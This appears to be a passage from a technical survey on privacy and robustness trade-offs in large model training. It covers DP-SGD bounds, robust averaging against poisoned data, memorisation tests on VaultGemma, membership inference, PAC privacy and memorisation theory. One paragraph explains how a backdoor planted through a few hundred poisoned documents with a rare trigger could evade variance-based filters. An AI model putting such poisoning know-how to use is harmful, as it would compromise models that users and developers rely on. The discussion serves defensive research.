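The √d in the formula comes from a worst case in which the loss is sensitive to noise in every direction. But the loss of a model with a trillion parameters might depend on only 100 combinations of them. DP-SGD would still add noise to all trillion parameters and move them far from where they started, but almost none of that movement would affect the loss. The drop in accuracy would then be proportional to √100, which is 10, instead of the square root of a trillion, which is a million.

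Real gradients rarely lie in exactly 100 directions. Li and colleagues therefore introduce a weaker condition, restricted Lipschitz continuity. For each number k, choose the k directions that capture the gradient of the average loss best, and let G_k be the greatest length that can remain outside them. G_0 is then the greatest length of the whole gradient, and G_k gets smaller as k increases. If G_k is at most G_0/k^c for some c above 1/2, then DP-SGD ends with a loss above the minimum by at most about

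G_0 · D · ( √log(1/δ) / (εn) )^(2c/(1+2c)),

where D is now the distance from the starting point to the best parameters. The number of parameters doesn't appear. With c = 1, ε = 1, a million examples and G_0 · D = 1, the excess loss is about 0.0001 (ignoring constants and the logarithm), however large the model is. For a model with a trillion parameters, the general formula gives 1, which is no guarantee at all.

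To prove this, Li and colleagues sort the directions into groups: the k most important ones, then the next k, the next 2k, the next 4k and so on. The gradient is strong in the early groups, but they contain too few directions to collect much noise. The later groups collect a lot of noise, but the gradient there is too weak for the noise to matter much. Dividing the directions into just two groups wouldn't work, because the noise in the larger group would still grow like √d. (Li and colleagues also mention concurrent work that replaces d with the total curvature of the loss across all directions.)

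Li and colleagues' theorem doesn't contradict Bassily and colleagues' lower bound, even though that bound applies to losses whose gradients lie in only a few directions. The lower bound requires the parameters to stay within a bounded region, and the theorem does not. In a bounded region, noise in directions that don't affect the loss can use up the distance the parameters are allowed to move.

Li and colleagues first checked the theory on an artificial problem, finding a central point among 10,000 data points at ε = 2. The error grew with the number of dimensions when every direction mattered equally, but stayed almost constant when importance fell quickly from one direction to the next.

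They then fine-tuned DistilRoBERTa, a small pretrained language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They trained about 7 million parameters at ε = 8 on more than 60,000 examples and got around 90% accuracy, compared with 92% without privacy. They collected 2,000 gradients from this training and found the 100 directions that captured most of them. When they repeated the training with the gradients restricted to those directions, and with noise still added to all 7 million parameters, the model did as well as before.

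That is good evidence that the useful signal lies in few directions, but it doesn't establish the theorem's condition, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. In their measurements, the strength of the k-th direction falls roughly in proportion to 1/k^0.6. If that pattern held for all 2,000 gradients, about 45% of a typical gradient's length would remain outside the top 100 directions, while the condition allows less than 10% of the greatest gradient length. Some of the remainder is probably sampling noise, because each gradient came from one batch and the condition concerns the whole dataset.

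A bigger doubt is whether the favourable structure exists before pretraining. DistilRoBERTa had already learned from public text without privacy protection. Li and colleagues point out that image classifiers with 10 to 20 million parameters lose a lot of accuracy when trained privately from scratch. The number of parameters doesn't by itself determine how much accuracy a model loses, but the favourable structure might exist only in pretrained models.

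*Privacy for Free in the Overparameterized Regime* (2024) studies random feature models, which use no pretraining. They pass inputs through a fixed random layer and train only the layer after it. If the inputs have d coordinates and the number of examples is well above d but well below d^(3/2), privacy adds negligible loss on new data, even for very small ε. With 10,000 coordinates, that range lies between 10,000 and a million examples. The result holds even when the model has far more parameters than examples.

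This happens because the loss on new data stops improving once n is around d and stays level throughout this range. The extra examples don't improve accuracy, so the trainer can use them for privacy. Language models generally continue to improve with more text, so they may have no such surplus. A developer who used extra text for privacy would give up the improvement it could otherwise have brought.

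### Averages that resist attackers

More data doesn't remove the harm from poisoning a fixed fraction of the data. For linear regression, *Efficient Algorithms and Lower Bounds for Robust Linear Regression* (2018) notes that an error proportional to the poisoned fraction is unavoidable even with infinite data. Optimists can still hope that the remaining error is small and doesn't grow with the size of the model.

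For a long time, the error caused by poisoned data seemed bound to grow with the number of dimensions. An estimate of a single number is easy to protect by using the median instead of the average. In many dimensions, the Tukey median, the point lying deepest inside the data from every direction, is robust but too hard to compute. The geometric median, which minimises the total distance to the data, is easy to compute, but Lai, Rao and Vempala (2016) show in *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance* that its error grows like √d, where d is the number of dimensions.

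Throwing out the obvious outliers and averaging the rest has the same problem. Suppose honest vectors vary by about 1 in every coordinate. Each lies about √d from the average, so an attacker's vector at that distance doesn't stand out. If attackers make up a fraction η of the data and all choose the same direction, they shift the average by η√d. With a trillion parameters and η = 0.001, the shift is 1,000, the same as the error in El-Mhamdi and colleagues' example. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) says that the severe drawbacks of robust methods in high dimensions had long troubled statisticians.

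In 2016 two groups independently found efficient methods without this loss. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, observed that attackers can shift an average a long way only if many of their vectors lie far out in the same direction. That increases the variance in that direction, which a computer can detect. One of their methods is a filter that works like this:

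1. Find the direction in which the vectors vary most.
2. If they vary no more than honest data would, return their average.
3. Otherwise, remove vectors that lie far out in that direction and start again.

The filter works because moving malicious vectors farther out increases the variance faster than it shifts the average. If a fraction η of the vectors lie at a distance r in one direction, they shift the average by ηr but add about ηr² to the variance. In the example, r is a million, so the attackers increase the variance in their direction from 1 to about a billion. To add no more than 1 to the variance, they would have to keep their vectors within a distance of 1/√η, about 32. They could then shift the average by only √η, about 0.03.

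Diakonikolas and colleagues first proved their results for particular distributions, such as Gaussians, and later extended them to much weaker assumptions. If the honest data have bounded covariance (variance of at most σ² in every direction), poisoning causes an error of order σ√η in any number of dimensions. *Differential privacy and robust statistics in high dimensions* (2021) notes that no method can improve on that order in general. An honest minority might lie σ/√η away from everyone else, and its vectors would look just like an attack.

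Lai and colleagues' method instead limits the influence of outliers, then divides the directions into the half with more variance and the half with less. Attackers can't have moved the average far in the less variable half, so the method keeps the ordinary average there. It repeats the procedure on the other half until only one dimension is left, where it takes the median. The error still contains a factor of √log d, where d is the number of dimensions, but for a trillion dimensions that factor is only about 5, compared with a million for √d. Their program handled 5,000 samples with 500 dimensions in a couple of seconds on a laptop.

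This history supports the view that accuracy losses may come from current methods. Statisticians had a robust estimator that they couldn't compute, and the ones they could compute weren't robust enough, until new algorithms closed most of the gap. But some gaps may be permanent. *Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability* (2020) cites hardness results which suggest that efficient methods can't achieve an error better than √η without assumptions about the covariance. Even for Gaussian data with unknown covariance, earlier work suggested that an efficient method would need a number of samples proportional to d² to do better. *SoS Certificates for Sparse Singular Values and Their Applications* (2024) gives a method that needs fewer samples if the poisoned fraction is slightly smaller than the earlier work assumed.

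### How honest people differ

For vectors with a typical length of a million, the minimum error is 1,000 in El-Mhamdi and colleagues' example, while an error of about 0.03 is achievable under bounded covariance. Both figures are correct, but they assume the vectors are distributed differently. In El-Mhamdi and colleagues' construction, the honest vectors lie at opposite ends of a line, and their standard deviation along it is around 63,000. Multiplying that by √0.001 gives 2,000, which agrees with their figure up to a small constant. If vectors of the same length were spread evenly over a trillion directions, their standard deviation in each would be 1, and the same calculation would give about 0.03. The error therefore depends on how much honest gradients vary in their most variable direction, which neither side measures for language models.

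El-Mhamdi and colleagues give three reasons to expect large differences between users. One is that each person supplies little data. If individual gradients have a variance of 1 in each coordinate, the average gradient of someone with 1,000 examples typically lies √(d/1,000) from where it would be with unlimited data, where d is the number of parameters. For a trillion parameters, that distance is about 32,000. But the variation is spread over all directions, so the variance in any one direction is only 0.001. A method like the filter depends on that variance, so with enough users this kind of difference does little harm.

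Heavy tails are a more serious objection. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite evidence that the lengths of language gradients follow a power law, so a few are far longer than the rest. These few could make σ very large, which would make the guarantee of σ√η weak. Clipping would reduce σ but would again distort the average.

People also disagree about how to complete a sentence such as "the greatest of all time tennis player is". Some would write Roger Federer, others Serena Williams or Rafael Nadal, and collecting more text from each person wouldn't make their gradients match. If the gradients from a small group of Nadal supporters were far enough from everyone else's, a filter would remove them along with those from any attackers promoting Nadal, which is the dilemma in El-Mhamdi and colleagues' proof.

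The number of samples is another obstacle. According to *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (2019), about d · log d/η samples are enough for an error of order √η under bounded covariance. With a trillion parameters (d = 10¹²) and η = 0.001, that is nearly 3 × 10¹⁶ samples, more than three million times the number of people on Earth. A method that is also private needs at least about d/(εη) samples, which is 10¹⁵ at ε = 1.

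Most of this requirement comes from sampling error rather than attackers. Even if all of a billion users were honest, their average would differ from the true mean by around √(d/n), which is 32. Attackers could hide more easily in such a small sample, because honest vectors happen to vary a lot in some directions. A bound in *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) limits the variance in any direction to the order of d · log d/n, or about 28,000. At that variance, one attacker in a thousand could shift the average by about 5, which is still less than the error from having too few users.

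These estimates leave out constants, and practical tests are less encouraging. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025) compared robust methods on embeddings, the lists of numbers that models use to represent words, texts and images. One test planted embeddings of dog pictures among honest data made up of embeddings of cat pictures. One method clearly beat the ordinary average and nearly matched the average of the honest data alone. Most others did no better than the ordinary average, and one filtering method did much worse when it lacked information about the honest data's distribution. Even with many more samples than dimensions and 10% of the data corrupted, only two methods clearly improved on the ordinary average.

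A small error in the average may also be enough for a backdoor. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents made up so little of the training data, measured in tokens, that √η was only about 0.001. The backdoor still worked, perhaps because almost no honest text contained the trigger, which left little to counteract the planted text. A filter that looks for unusually high variance could easily miss such an attack. Honest gradients vary very little in the direction that the trigger affects, so attackers can add some variance there without exceeding what is normal in other directions.

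## The argument that the usual privacy guarantee is the wrong measure

Any estimate of how much accuracy a model must lose to be private depends on how we measure privacy, and the theorems on both sides use ε. Some critics say that an ε guarantee leaves out much of what people want to keep secret. If so, a model that kept those things secret would lose more accuracy than today's private models have. Others say that the guarantee protects against attackers far more powerful than any real one, so developers give up accuracy for very little practical benefit.

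### Secrets that other people hold

El-Mhamdi and colleagues object that even a privacy unit covering everything a person has written doesn't protect secrets that appear in other people's data. Parents discuss their child's problems by email, careless employees leak trade secrets, and rumours about a celebrity spread across social media. The person exposed wrote none of this text, so removing all of that person's own data would change nothing. El-Mhamdi and colleagues compare this to genetics, where police identified the Golden State Killer from DNA evidence without having his DNA on record. They would like to treat privacy as a collective problem, and mention correlated differential privacy, a variant that accounts for links between people's data.

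Critics of the usual guarantee are right about what it leaves out, but a stronger guarantee would limit what the model can learn. Limiting the influence of any set of twenty pages would protect a phone number that appears on twenty pages, but it would also stop the model from learning most facts that only twenty pages mention.

Protecting people instead of sequences also requires the trainer to know which data belongs to whom. In *Five things privacy experts know about AI*, Damien Desfontaines, a privacy consultant who writes as Ted, calls this "fundamentally impossible" for data crawled from the open web. He still considers differential privacy the only robust protection against memorisation. He recommends using it for fine-tuning data with clear identifiers, or training a smaller model entirely on data that the developer understands.

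El-Mhamdi and colleagues, by contrast, write that it is usually possible to trace data to whoever provided it. That is true of a platform with user accounts, but a copied web page may have no identifiable author. They also point out that writing style often reveals who wrote a text, although a trainer who used it to identify anonymous writers would create a new privacy problem. Even perfect authorship records would link the newsletter to its editor, not to the woman whose number it contains.

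### Two tests of VaultGemma

Google's VaultGemma, which has a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 for each sequence, lets us see how much this matters in practice. *VaultGemma* describes a test in which Google sampled about a million passages uniformly across the model's training data, gave the model 50 tokens of each, and checked whether it produced the next 50. Every earlier Gemma model, trained without differential privacy, reproduced some of its training text. VaultGemma reproduced none, even when Google counted near copies that differed by up to 10%. With no successes in a million attempts, the true rate for passages sampled this way is probably below about three in a million.

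Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, tested passages that a model would be much more likely to memorise. They used 14,460 passages of 100 tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text, each of which occurs there at least five times. The first 50 tokens had to have only one continuation anywhere in the Pile, and the continuation couldn't simply repeat itself or the prompt. They found these rates:

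| Model | Exact copies | Copies differing by less than 10% |
|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma (1 billion parameters) | 7.6% | 12.7% |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | 10.7% | 18.2% |
| Gemma 2 (2 billion) | 10.9% | 17.1% |
| Gemma (7 billion) | 13.6% | 21.2% |

With five attempts at each passage, VaultGemma's rate of exact copies rose to 9.8%, and Gemma 2's to 13.6%.

Both results can be true because most of Google's sample probably consisted of text that occurs only once, which even unprotected models rarely reproduce. Repetition weakens the guarantee because each copy of a document counts as a separate unit, and Google's data preparation added repetition. Google could sample a document up to seven times, although it sampled documents from most sources fewer than three times. If a document appears seven times in the training data, with each copy inside a single sequence, the group privacy rule gives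 it a guarantee of only ε = 14 and δ ≈ 0.0009. The factor e^14 is about 1.2 million, so this guarantee offers practically no protection.

Together, however, the two results limit how common passages like those Diwan and colleagues selected could be in Google's data. If they made up one in a thousand of Google's passages, a sample of a million would contain about a thousand, and VaultGemma would have completed about 76 of them at a rate of 7.6%. Google found no completions, so such passages probably make up fewer than about 40 in a million. That is plausible, given how narrowly Diwan and colleagues selected theirs.

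VaultGemma may also have completed some passages without having memorised them. Google hasn't released the training data, so Diwan and colleagues couldn't check which passages were in it, and a model can complete text it has never seen if the text is predictable, like a standard software licence. VaultGemma is also less accurate than recent models trained without privacy, so it would predict fewer continuations correctly even if no model had memorised anything. Its rate is about 30% lower than Gemma 2's, but we can't attribute all of that difference to better protection.

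Given the first half of a SHA-1 hash, a random-looking string of 40 digits and letters that identifies a file, VaultGemma produced the second half. The chance of guessing those 20 characters is about 1 in 10²⁴, so the hash must have been in the training data. But it may have appeared there hundreds of times, in which case the model could reproduce it without violating the guarantee.

Diwan and colleagues also tried to extract personal information with prompts such as "You can call {name} at", and confirmed real people's details in 2 of 200 answers. This is weak evidence, because their six templates and ten names make only 60 different prompts, and with their settings the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. At least 140 of the 200 queries were therefore repeats. Diwan and colleagues acknowledge that the result isn't calibrated evidence of memorisation.

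A better experiment would plant the secrets in the training data. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (2026) does this for fine-tuning, after checking that the planted text doesn't already occur in the fine-tuning data. It also reports each secret's surprisal, −log₂ of the probability that the original model would produce it. A secret with a surprisal of 20 bits would appear by chance about once in a million attempts, so a model that often produces it after fine-tuning has almost certainly memorised it. To test VaultGemma this way, Google would have had to plant secrets before pretraining.

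### What realistic attackers can learn

The proof behind DP-SGD covers an attacker who sees the model after every update, knows all the other training data and can insert false gradients. Real attackers usually see only the finished model, and often only its answers. Some researchers have therefore accepted guarantees that are almost meaningless in theory. *Adversary Instantiation* (Nasr, Song and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work arguing that language models trained with ε = 100,000 might be safe in practice.

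Nasr and colleagues measured how much attackers of different strengths can learn. For the weakest attacker, they trained small image classifiers with DP-SGD, sometimes including one extra random image and sometimes leaving it out. The attacker then guessed that the image had been included if the finished model's loss on it was low. This is a membership inference attack. Differential privacy limits how well it can work, so the attacker's results imply a minimum for the true ε. If we ignore δ, that minimum is

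ε ≥ ln(true positive rate / false positive rate).

On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the attacker correctly identified 1.7% of the images included in training and wrongly flagged 0.2% of the others. The proven guarantee was ε = 4, but Nasr and colleagues could establish only that the true ε was at least 0.31.

Part of that gap comes from the small number of trials. Putting the two rates directly into the formula gives ln(8.5), or about 2.1. Nasr and colleagues report 0.31 because 1,000 trials produced only about two false alarms, so they had to allow for the true false positive rate being higher. The evidence is consistent with a leak much smaller than the proof allows, but also with one about half the proof's limit.

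They then gave the attacker more power. An image designed to leave a strong trace in the model leaked more than a random one did. Letting the attacker see every intermediate model helped surprisingly little. When the attacker could also choose the whole dataset and insert false gradients, the measured ε matched the proven value of 2 on handwritten digits. Better accounting therefore can't lower ε further, as the moments accountant once did, without new assumptions about the attacker. Assuming less control over the data and gradients would probably help most, since hiding the intermediate models made little difference.

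There is also evidence about language models. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) applied LiRA, one of the strongest known attacks, to models with 10 million to a billion parameters. The attacker trains many reference models, some with a given text and some without it, and checks which group the target model resembles more. Hayes and colleagues trained their reference models on more than 20 billion tokens. The attack worked, but in practical settings its AUC stayed below 0.7. The AUC is the probability that the attack scores a random training text above a random text from outside the training data, so guessing gives 0.5.

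Differential privacy with ε of about 0.85 and a negligible δ would guarantee an AUC of at most 0.7. By this measure, ordinary pretraining already leaks no more than a fairly strong guarantee would allow. But the AUC is an average, so an attacker who identified 40% of the training texts with certainty and guessed about all the others would also score 0.7. Differential privacy at ε = 0.85 would rule out such certainty.

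Membership is also an odd measure of the risk that a model will reveal a phone number. An attacker normally needs the newsletter to test whether it was in the training data, and so already has the number. A stranger who gets the woman's number by typing in her name is extracting text, and a low AUC for membership tests doesn't rule that out.

### PAC privacy

PAC privacy tries to limit what attackers can infer without guarding against every possible dataset. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a term from learning theory.) Its user specifies a procedure for drawing the secret dataset at random. The attacker knows that procedure and has unlimited computing power, but doesn't know the result of the draw. Suppose the attacker would guess some fact about the secret correctly with probability q before seeing the output, and with probability p afterwards. Then

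p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ I,

where I is the mutual information between the secret and the output, a measure of how much the output reveals about the secret on average. If the attacker has to guess whether one record is in the secret dataset and q is 1/2, then I = 0.25 allows a success rate of up to about 84%, and I = 0 allows only 50%. Differential privacy at ε = 2 caps a similar guess at 88.1%.

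The trainer keeps I small by adding noise based on how much the output would vary between possible secret datasets. If the output's standard deviation in direction i is sᵢ, Gaussian noise with a total variance of (Σsᵢ)²/(2I) is enough. The formula doesn't contain the number of parameters, and a direction in which the output never varies needs no noise. This makes PAC privacy attractive for large models, since differential privacy adds noise in every direction.

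Ertan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PACZERO*, use this idea to fine-tune language models:

1. The trainer takes 1,000 examples and forms 128 overlapping subsets, with each example in exactly 64 of them. One subset, chosen at random, is the secret.
2. At every step, the trainer picks a random direction for changing the parameters and measures how each example's loss changes along it.
3. The trainer averages these measurements within each subset and keeps only the sign, which means either "move forward" or "move back".
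4. If all 128 subsets give the same sign, the trainer follows it, and this reveals nothing about which subset is the secret. If they disagree, the trainer uses the secret subset's sign but sometimes flips it. In the strictest version, the trainer follows the majority of all the subsets instead.

The strictest version has I = 0. These are its results for OPT-6.7B, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, on classifying film reviews and answering questions about a text. DPZero and DP-AggZO are differentially private methods that also test random directions:

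| Method | Film reviews (accuracy) | Questions (F1 score) |
|---|---|---|
| PACZero, I = 0 | 91.6% | 77.1 |
| DPZero, ε = 2 | 92.7% | 78.5 |
| DP-AggZO, ε = 2 | 93.8% | 82.9 |
| Random directions without privacy | 93.6% | 75.2 |

Across sixteen combinations of model, task and type of fine-tuning, PACZero at I = 0 was never more than two points below the non-private version. This is limited evidence that privacy barely reduces accuracy, because the non-private version is a weak method. DP-AggZO scored higher than it on both tasks in the table, because DP-AggZO combines 16 random directions at each step instead of using one. PACZero does better when compared with strict differential privacy. On film reviews with a smaller model, it reached 90.1% at I = 0, while the best differentially private run at ε ≤ 1 reached 86.9%.

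PACZero's guarantee hides only which of the 128 subsets was the secret one. At I = 0 the trainer follows the majority of all the subsets, so all 1,000 examples influence the model. If the examples were a clinic's patient records, an attacker might still learn that someone was a patient there, or what their record contained. Ertan and colleagues acknowledge this, since their theorem assumes that the attacker already knows all 1,000 records. They also tried nine membership attacks, which did no better than chance, but those attacks tried to distinguish the secret subset from the other examples, and the strictest version treats both the same way.

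### Private text generation

A company that lets people use a model only through an interface could protect the text the model produces instead of its parameters. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026), in *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, did this with GPT-2-small, an old model with 124 million parameters. They trained 128 small add-ons for it on overlapping subsets of about 2,000 Wikipedia articles. One subset is again the secret. For every token, each add-on votes for a candidate, and the system adds noise to the vote of the add-on trained on the secret subset, according to how much the votes disagree. In 83.4% of positions, all the add-ons agreed, so no noise was necessary.

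Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani allow each token to reveal at most 2⁻³² units of information, so a million tokens reveal at most 0.00023 units. When the total information revealed, I, is small, the attacker's success rate is at most about 1/2 + √(I/2), which here is 51.08%. When the model always chose its most likely token, it predicted 38.2% of tokens correctly before fine-tuning, 43.9% after fine-tuning without privacy, and 42.4% after fine-tuning with PAC privacy. The private version therefore kept 74% of the improvement from fine-tuning.

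Accuracy barely changed between loose and strict privacy budgets. Noise only replaces one add-on's prediction with another's, and in 70% of the disagreements no add-on had predicted the right token anyway. But running all 128 add-ons takes about five times as long as running one model.

They also compared their system with PMixED, which generates text with differential privacy. Both systems limited the accuracy of membership guesses to about 73%. After a million tokens, the PAC system kept 98% of the improvement that its noise-free version achieved, while PMixED kept at most 3%. PMixED has to divide a fixed privacy budget among all the tokens, so its output gets closer to the public model's as the number of tokens grows. But PMixED offers a stronger kind of guarantee. The small collection of articles also limited it to 32 models, while its developers had used 80.

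In one experiment, Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani planted a string by forcing exactly 64 of the 128 add-ons to reproduce it. Without noise, the system's output showed almost perfectly whether the secret subset contained the string. With a budget of 2⁻¹⁶ per token, the output gave no measurable sign of this. Yet the system still produced the string about half the time, whether or not it was in the secret subset. If the string had been the woman's phone number, a stranger couldn't have told whether the newsletter was in the secret subset, but would have had a good chance of getting her number. Differential privacy with a small ε would prevent this for a newsletter that appears only once, because it compares the model with one trained without the newsletter at all.

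## Does high accuracy require remembering single examples?

With a small ε, differential privacy prevents a model from learning a phone number that appears in only one newsletter. For the same reason, the model can't reliably learn the symptoms of a rare disease from the only page that describes them. How much accuracy this costs depends on how much a model gains from examples it sees only once. El-Mhamdi and colleagues expect the gain to be large, and they rely on a theory that Feldman (2019) set out in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*

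### The cost of ignoring rare cases

Feldman treats data as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as bird species photographed from different angles. A few are common, but a long tail of rare ones makes up a large share of the data. He also assumes that a learner can't reliably guess the right answer for a subpopulation it has never seen.

Suppose a company wants a model to forward each customer email to the right one of ten departments, and its staff have sorted 10,000 emails as training data. Common requests make up 70% of all emails. Another 20% consists of 2,000 uncommon kinds of request, each accounting for 1 in 10,000 emails. The last 10% consists of 100,000 oddities, each accounting for 1 in a million. On average, 736 of the uncommon kinds and 990 of the oddities will appear exactly once in the training data.

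If the model ignores these single examples and guesses, it will be right a tenth of the time. Guessing on the 736 uncommon kinds lowers accuracy by 736 × 0.0001 × 0.9, or 6.6 percentage points, while guessing on the 990 oddities lowers it by only 0.09 points. Ideally the model would remember the uncommon requests and forget the oddities, but it cannot distinguish the two groups because each example appeared only once in its training data. It has to remember them all to gain the 6.6 points.

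Feldman's theorem turns this into a bound for any learning method:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ · (expected number of single examples the model gets wrong).

The lowest achievable error isn't zero, because some subpopulations never appear in the training data at all. The number τ₁ is the average true frequency of a subpopulation that appeared once among n examples:

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹],

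where α is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation. The chance that it appears exactly once is proportional to α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, so the formula is an average of α weighted by that chance. For the emails, τ₁ is about 0.43/n. Multiplying it by the 1,726 single examples and by 0.9 gives a loss of 6.7 points, the sum of the two losses above.

Feldman's example uses a Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, τ₁ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the examples are the only one from their subpopulation. In a task with ten classes, a learner that guesses on those examples loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy, on top of an unavoidable error of about 15%.

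These losses depend on the long tail. If no subpopulation had a frequency close to 1/n, ignoring single examples would barely reduce accuracy. The losses also depend on the answers being hard to infer from the rest of the data. A model that can predict the right department from similar requests doesn't need to remember the email.

### How differential privacy limits memorisation

To connect this with privacy, Feldman defines the memorisation of an example as the probability that the model gets it right after training on it, minus the probability that the model gets it right after training on everything else. If those probabilities are 95% and 10%, the memorisation is 0.85. Differential privacy restricts exactly this kind of difference. If the best possible guess without the example is right with probability p, a private model can be right with a probability of at most

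e^ε · p + δ.

In the email example, p is 0.1. At ε = 1, the model can get at most 27% of the single examples right, so it loses at least 5.4 points of accuracy. At ε = 2, the limit rises to 74% and the minimum loss falls to 1.9 points. Above ε ≈ 2.3, the theorem no longer rules out a private model that remembers every email.

The bound is much stricter for facts that are hard to guess. With 1,000 equally likely answers, a private model at ε = 2 can be right at most 0.74% of the time, and the limit disappears only at about ε = 6.9. The theorem can therefore rule out almost all learning of names, dates and quantities that appear once in the training data, but it barely limits accuracy on questions with a few possible answers at the privacy budgets developers use.

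The loss also falls unevenly on different groups of people. In one of Feldman's calculations, a sixth of the data comes from a smaller group whose requests are as varied as everyone else's. Limiting memorisation to 0.5 costs the larger group 1.5 points and the smaller group 3.5. (With ten classes, this limit corresponds to ε ≈ 1.8.)

Image classifiers provide some evidence for the theory. Feldman cites work in which a private model read 82.7% of house numbers correctly, compared with 92.8% for the same model without privacy. In other work he cites, the images that private models got wrong were mostly outliers or unusual examples of their class, such as oddly written digits. The theory predicts this pattern, although noise and clipping might also hurt performance on unusual images for other reasons.

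Feldman and Zhang tested the theory more directly in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), without using any privacy method. They estimated how much each training image affected a network's answers, both on that image and on every test image. Removing the memorised images reduced accuracy significantly. They also found many memorised images whose removal made the network do much worse on one particular test image. The two images usually looked alike and were both unusual, so the network had apparently learned about a rare subpopulation from one example.

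This is good evidence that memorisation helps image classifiers, but it doesn't show how much of the utility gap for private models comes from lost memorisation. According to a survey of the field, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), it is unclear whether the theoretical results carry over to typical datasets.

### Remembering details that don't matter

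In Feldman's theorem, the model has to remember only an example's label, which for an email is the right department. Remembering the label might be harmless even if the email is private. But *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) describes tasks for which any sufficiently accurate method must store nearly everything about many of its training examples, including details that have nothing to do with the answer.

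Suppose each email has 10,000 yes-or-no features. Emails of the same kind always agree on a particular 400 of them, and the other features are random. A learner that has seen only one email of this kind can't tell which 400 matter, but it can store the whole email and compare new ones with it. A new email of the same kind will match on about 5,200 features, and an unrelated one on about 5,000, give or take 50, so the learner can easily tell them apart. If it stored only 1,000 features, the expected matches would be 520 and 500, give or take 16, and it would often be wrong. It therefore has to keep most of the email, perhaps including a customer's address.

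A private method can't do this. At ε = 2 and δ = 0, a model can contain at most about 2.9 bits of information about any one example, while this task requires thousands.

Brown and colleagues' argument covers only groups with a single example and uses rather artificial data. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, extend it to groups with several examples and to Gaussian clusters, which are closer to the way neural networks represent text. A learner with n examples of a group, each with d coordinates, must store about d/n bits of irrelevant information about them. For 10,000 coordinates, that is 10,000 bits for one example, but only 1,000 for ten together, or 100 each. In Brown and colleagues' task, the total falls by a factor of about four with each additional example. Comparing several examples reveals which details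 vary within the group, and the learner can discard those.

The theory also supports the optimists. Simple algorithms come close to these bounds, which shows that models trained on more examples of each kind can be accurate while storing much less about any one of them. No algorithm could do this without the additional examples.

Language models store irrelevant details. Feldman and colleagues cite an estimate that attackers could extract at least 0.852% of the training data of a 2023 version of ChatGPT, including personal addresses. They argue that the theory applies to language models because predicting the next token is a classification problem, and because the models represent similar contexts as nearby points, which form clusters of very different sizes. The analogy is plausible, but nobody has measured how much of its stored training data ChatGPT needed to be accurate.

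### What private language models fail to learn

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, tested whether private training makes language models generate more false statements. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model whose original training data ends in 2020, on newer Wikipedia articles, including 124 about AI and 231 about science, mixed with 20,000 others. GPT-J's original training data might have covered some of the concepts in the science articles, but it couldn't have covered most of the AI products.

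After fine-tuning, Ramesh and colleagues gave the model the title of an article and had it write the text. A second language model split the result into individual claims and checked each one against the real article. The table gives the average percentage of supported claims, with 95% confidence intervals for averages that count each topic equally:

| Model | AI topics | Science topics |
|---|---|---|
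| Fine-tuned without DP | 37.7 (33.2–42.0) | 56.1 (52.6–59.5) |
| Fine-tuned with DP, ε = 16 | 33.8 (29.2–38.2) | 53.6 (50.1–57.1) |
| Fine-tuned with DP, ε = 8 | 31.6 (27.3–35.7) | 53.5 (50.1–57.1) |
| Not fine-tuned | 32.9 (28.4–37.5) | 52.1 (48.9–55.0) |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised the AI score by 4.8 points. Private fine-tuning raised it by 0.9 points at ε = 16 and lowered it by 1.3 at ε = 8. On science topics, the private models kept a little over a third of the improvement from ordinary fine-tuning. The intervals overlap, but comparing the models directly is a more sensitive test because they all wrote about the same topics. In these comparisons, every difference between private and ordinary fine-tuning was statistically significant except the one for AI topics at ε = 16, which wasn't significant when each topic counted once.

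When these models hadn't learned a fact, they usually wrote something else instead of leaving it out. When Ramesh and colleagues asked about AlphaEvolve, an AI system from Google DeepMind, the non-private model described it as a tool for generating molecular structures, which is wrong but in the right area. Both private models described a shooter video game. The private models also spread their predictions over more possible next words, which makes a wrong word more likely when the model doesn't know the right one. Their knowledge of older Wikipedia articles was about as good as before.

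Human ratings also favored the non-private model. Five computer science students checked the models' claims about 30 AI topics. Both the non-private model and the private model (ε = 16) had received high automatic scores on half of the topics and low scores on the other half. On the high-scoring topics, the students found support in the source article for 54% of the non-private model's claims and 32% of the private model's. On the low-scoring topics, the figures were 19% and 9%. The automatic scores may therefore understate the difference, although they often differed from the students' ratings and 30 topics is a small sample.

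A more serious weakness of the comparison is that the non-private model received nearly 400 times as many updates as the private models. It trained on batches of 8 sequences for 15 passes through the data, while the private models used batches of 4,096 for 20 passes. A run with large batches and no noise would show how much of the difference comes from privacy itself.

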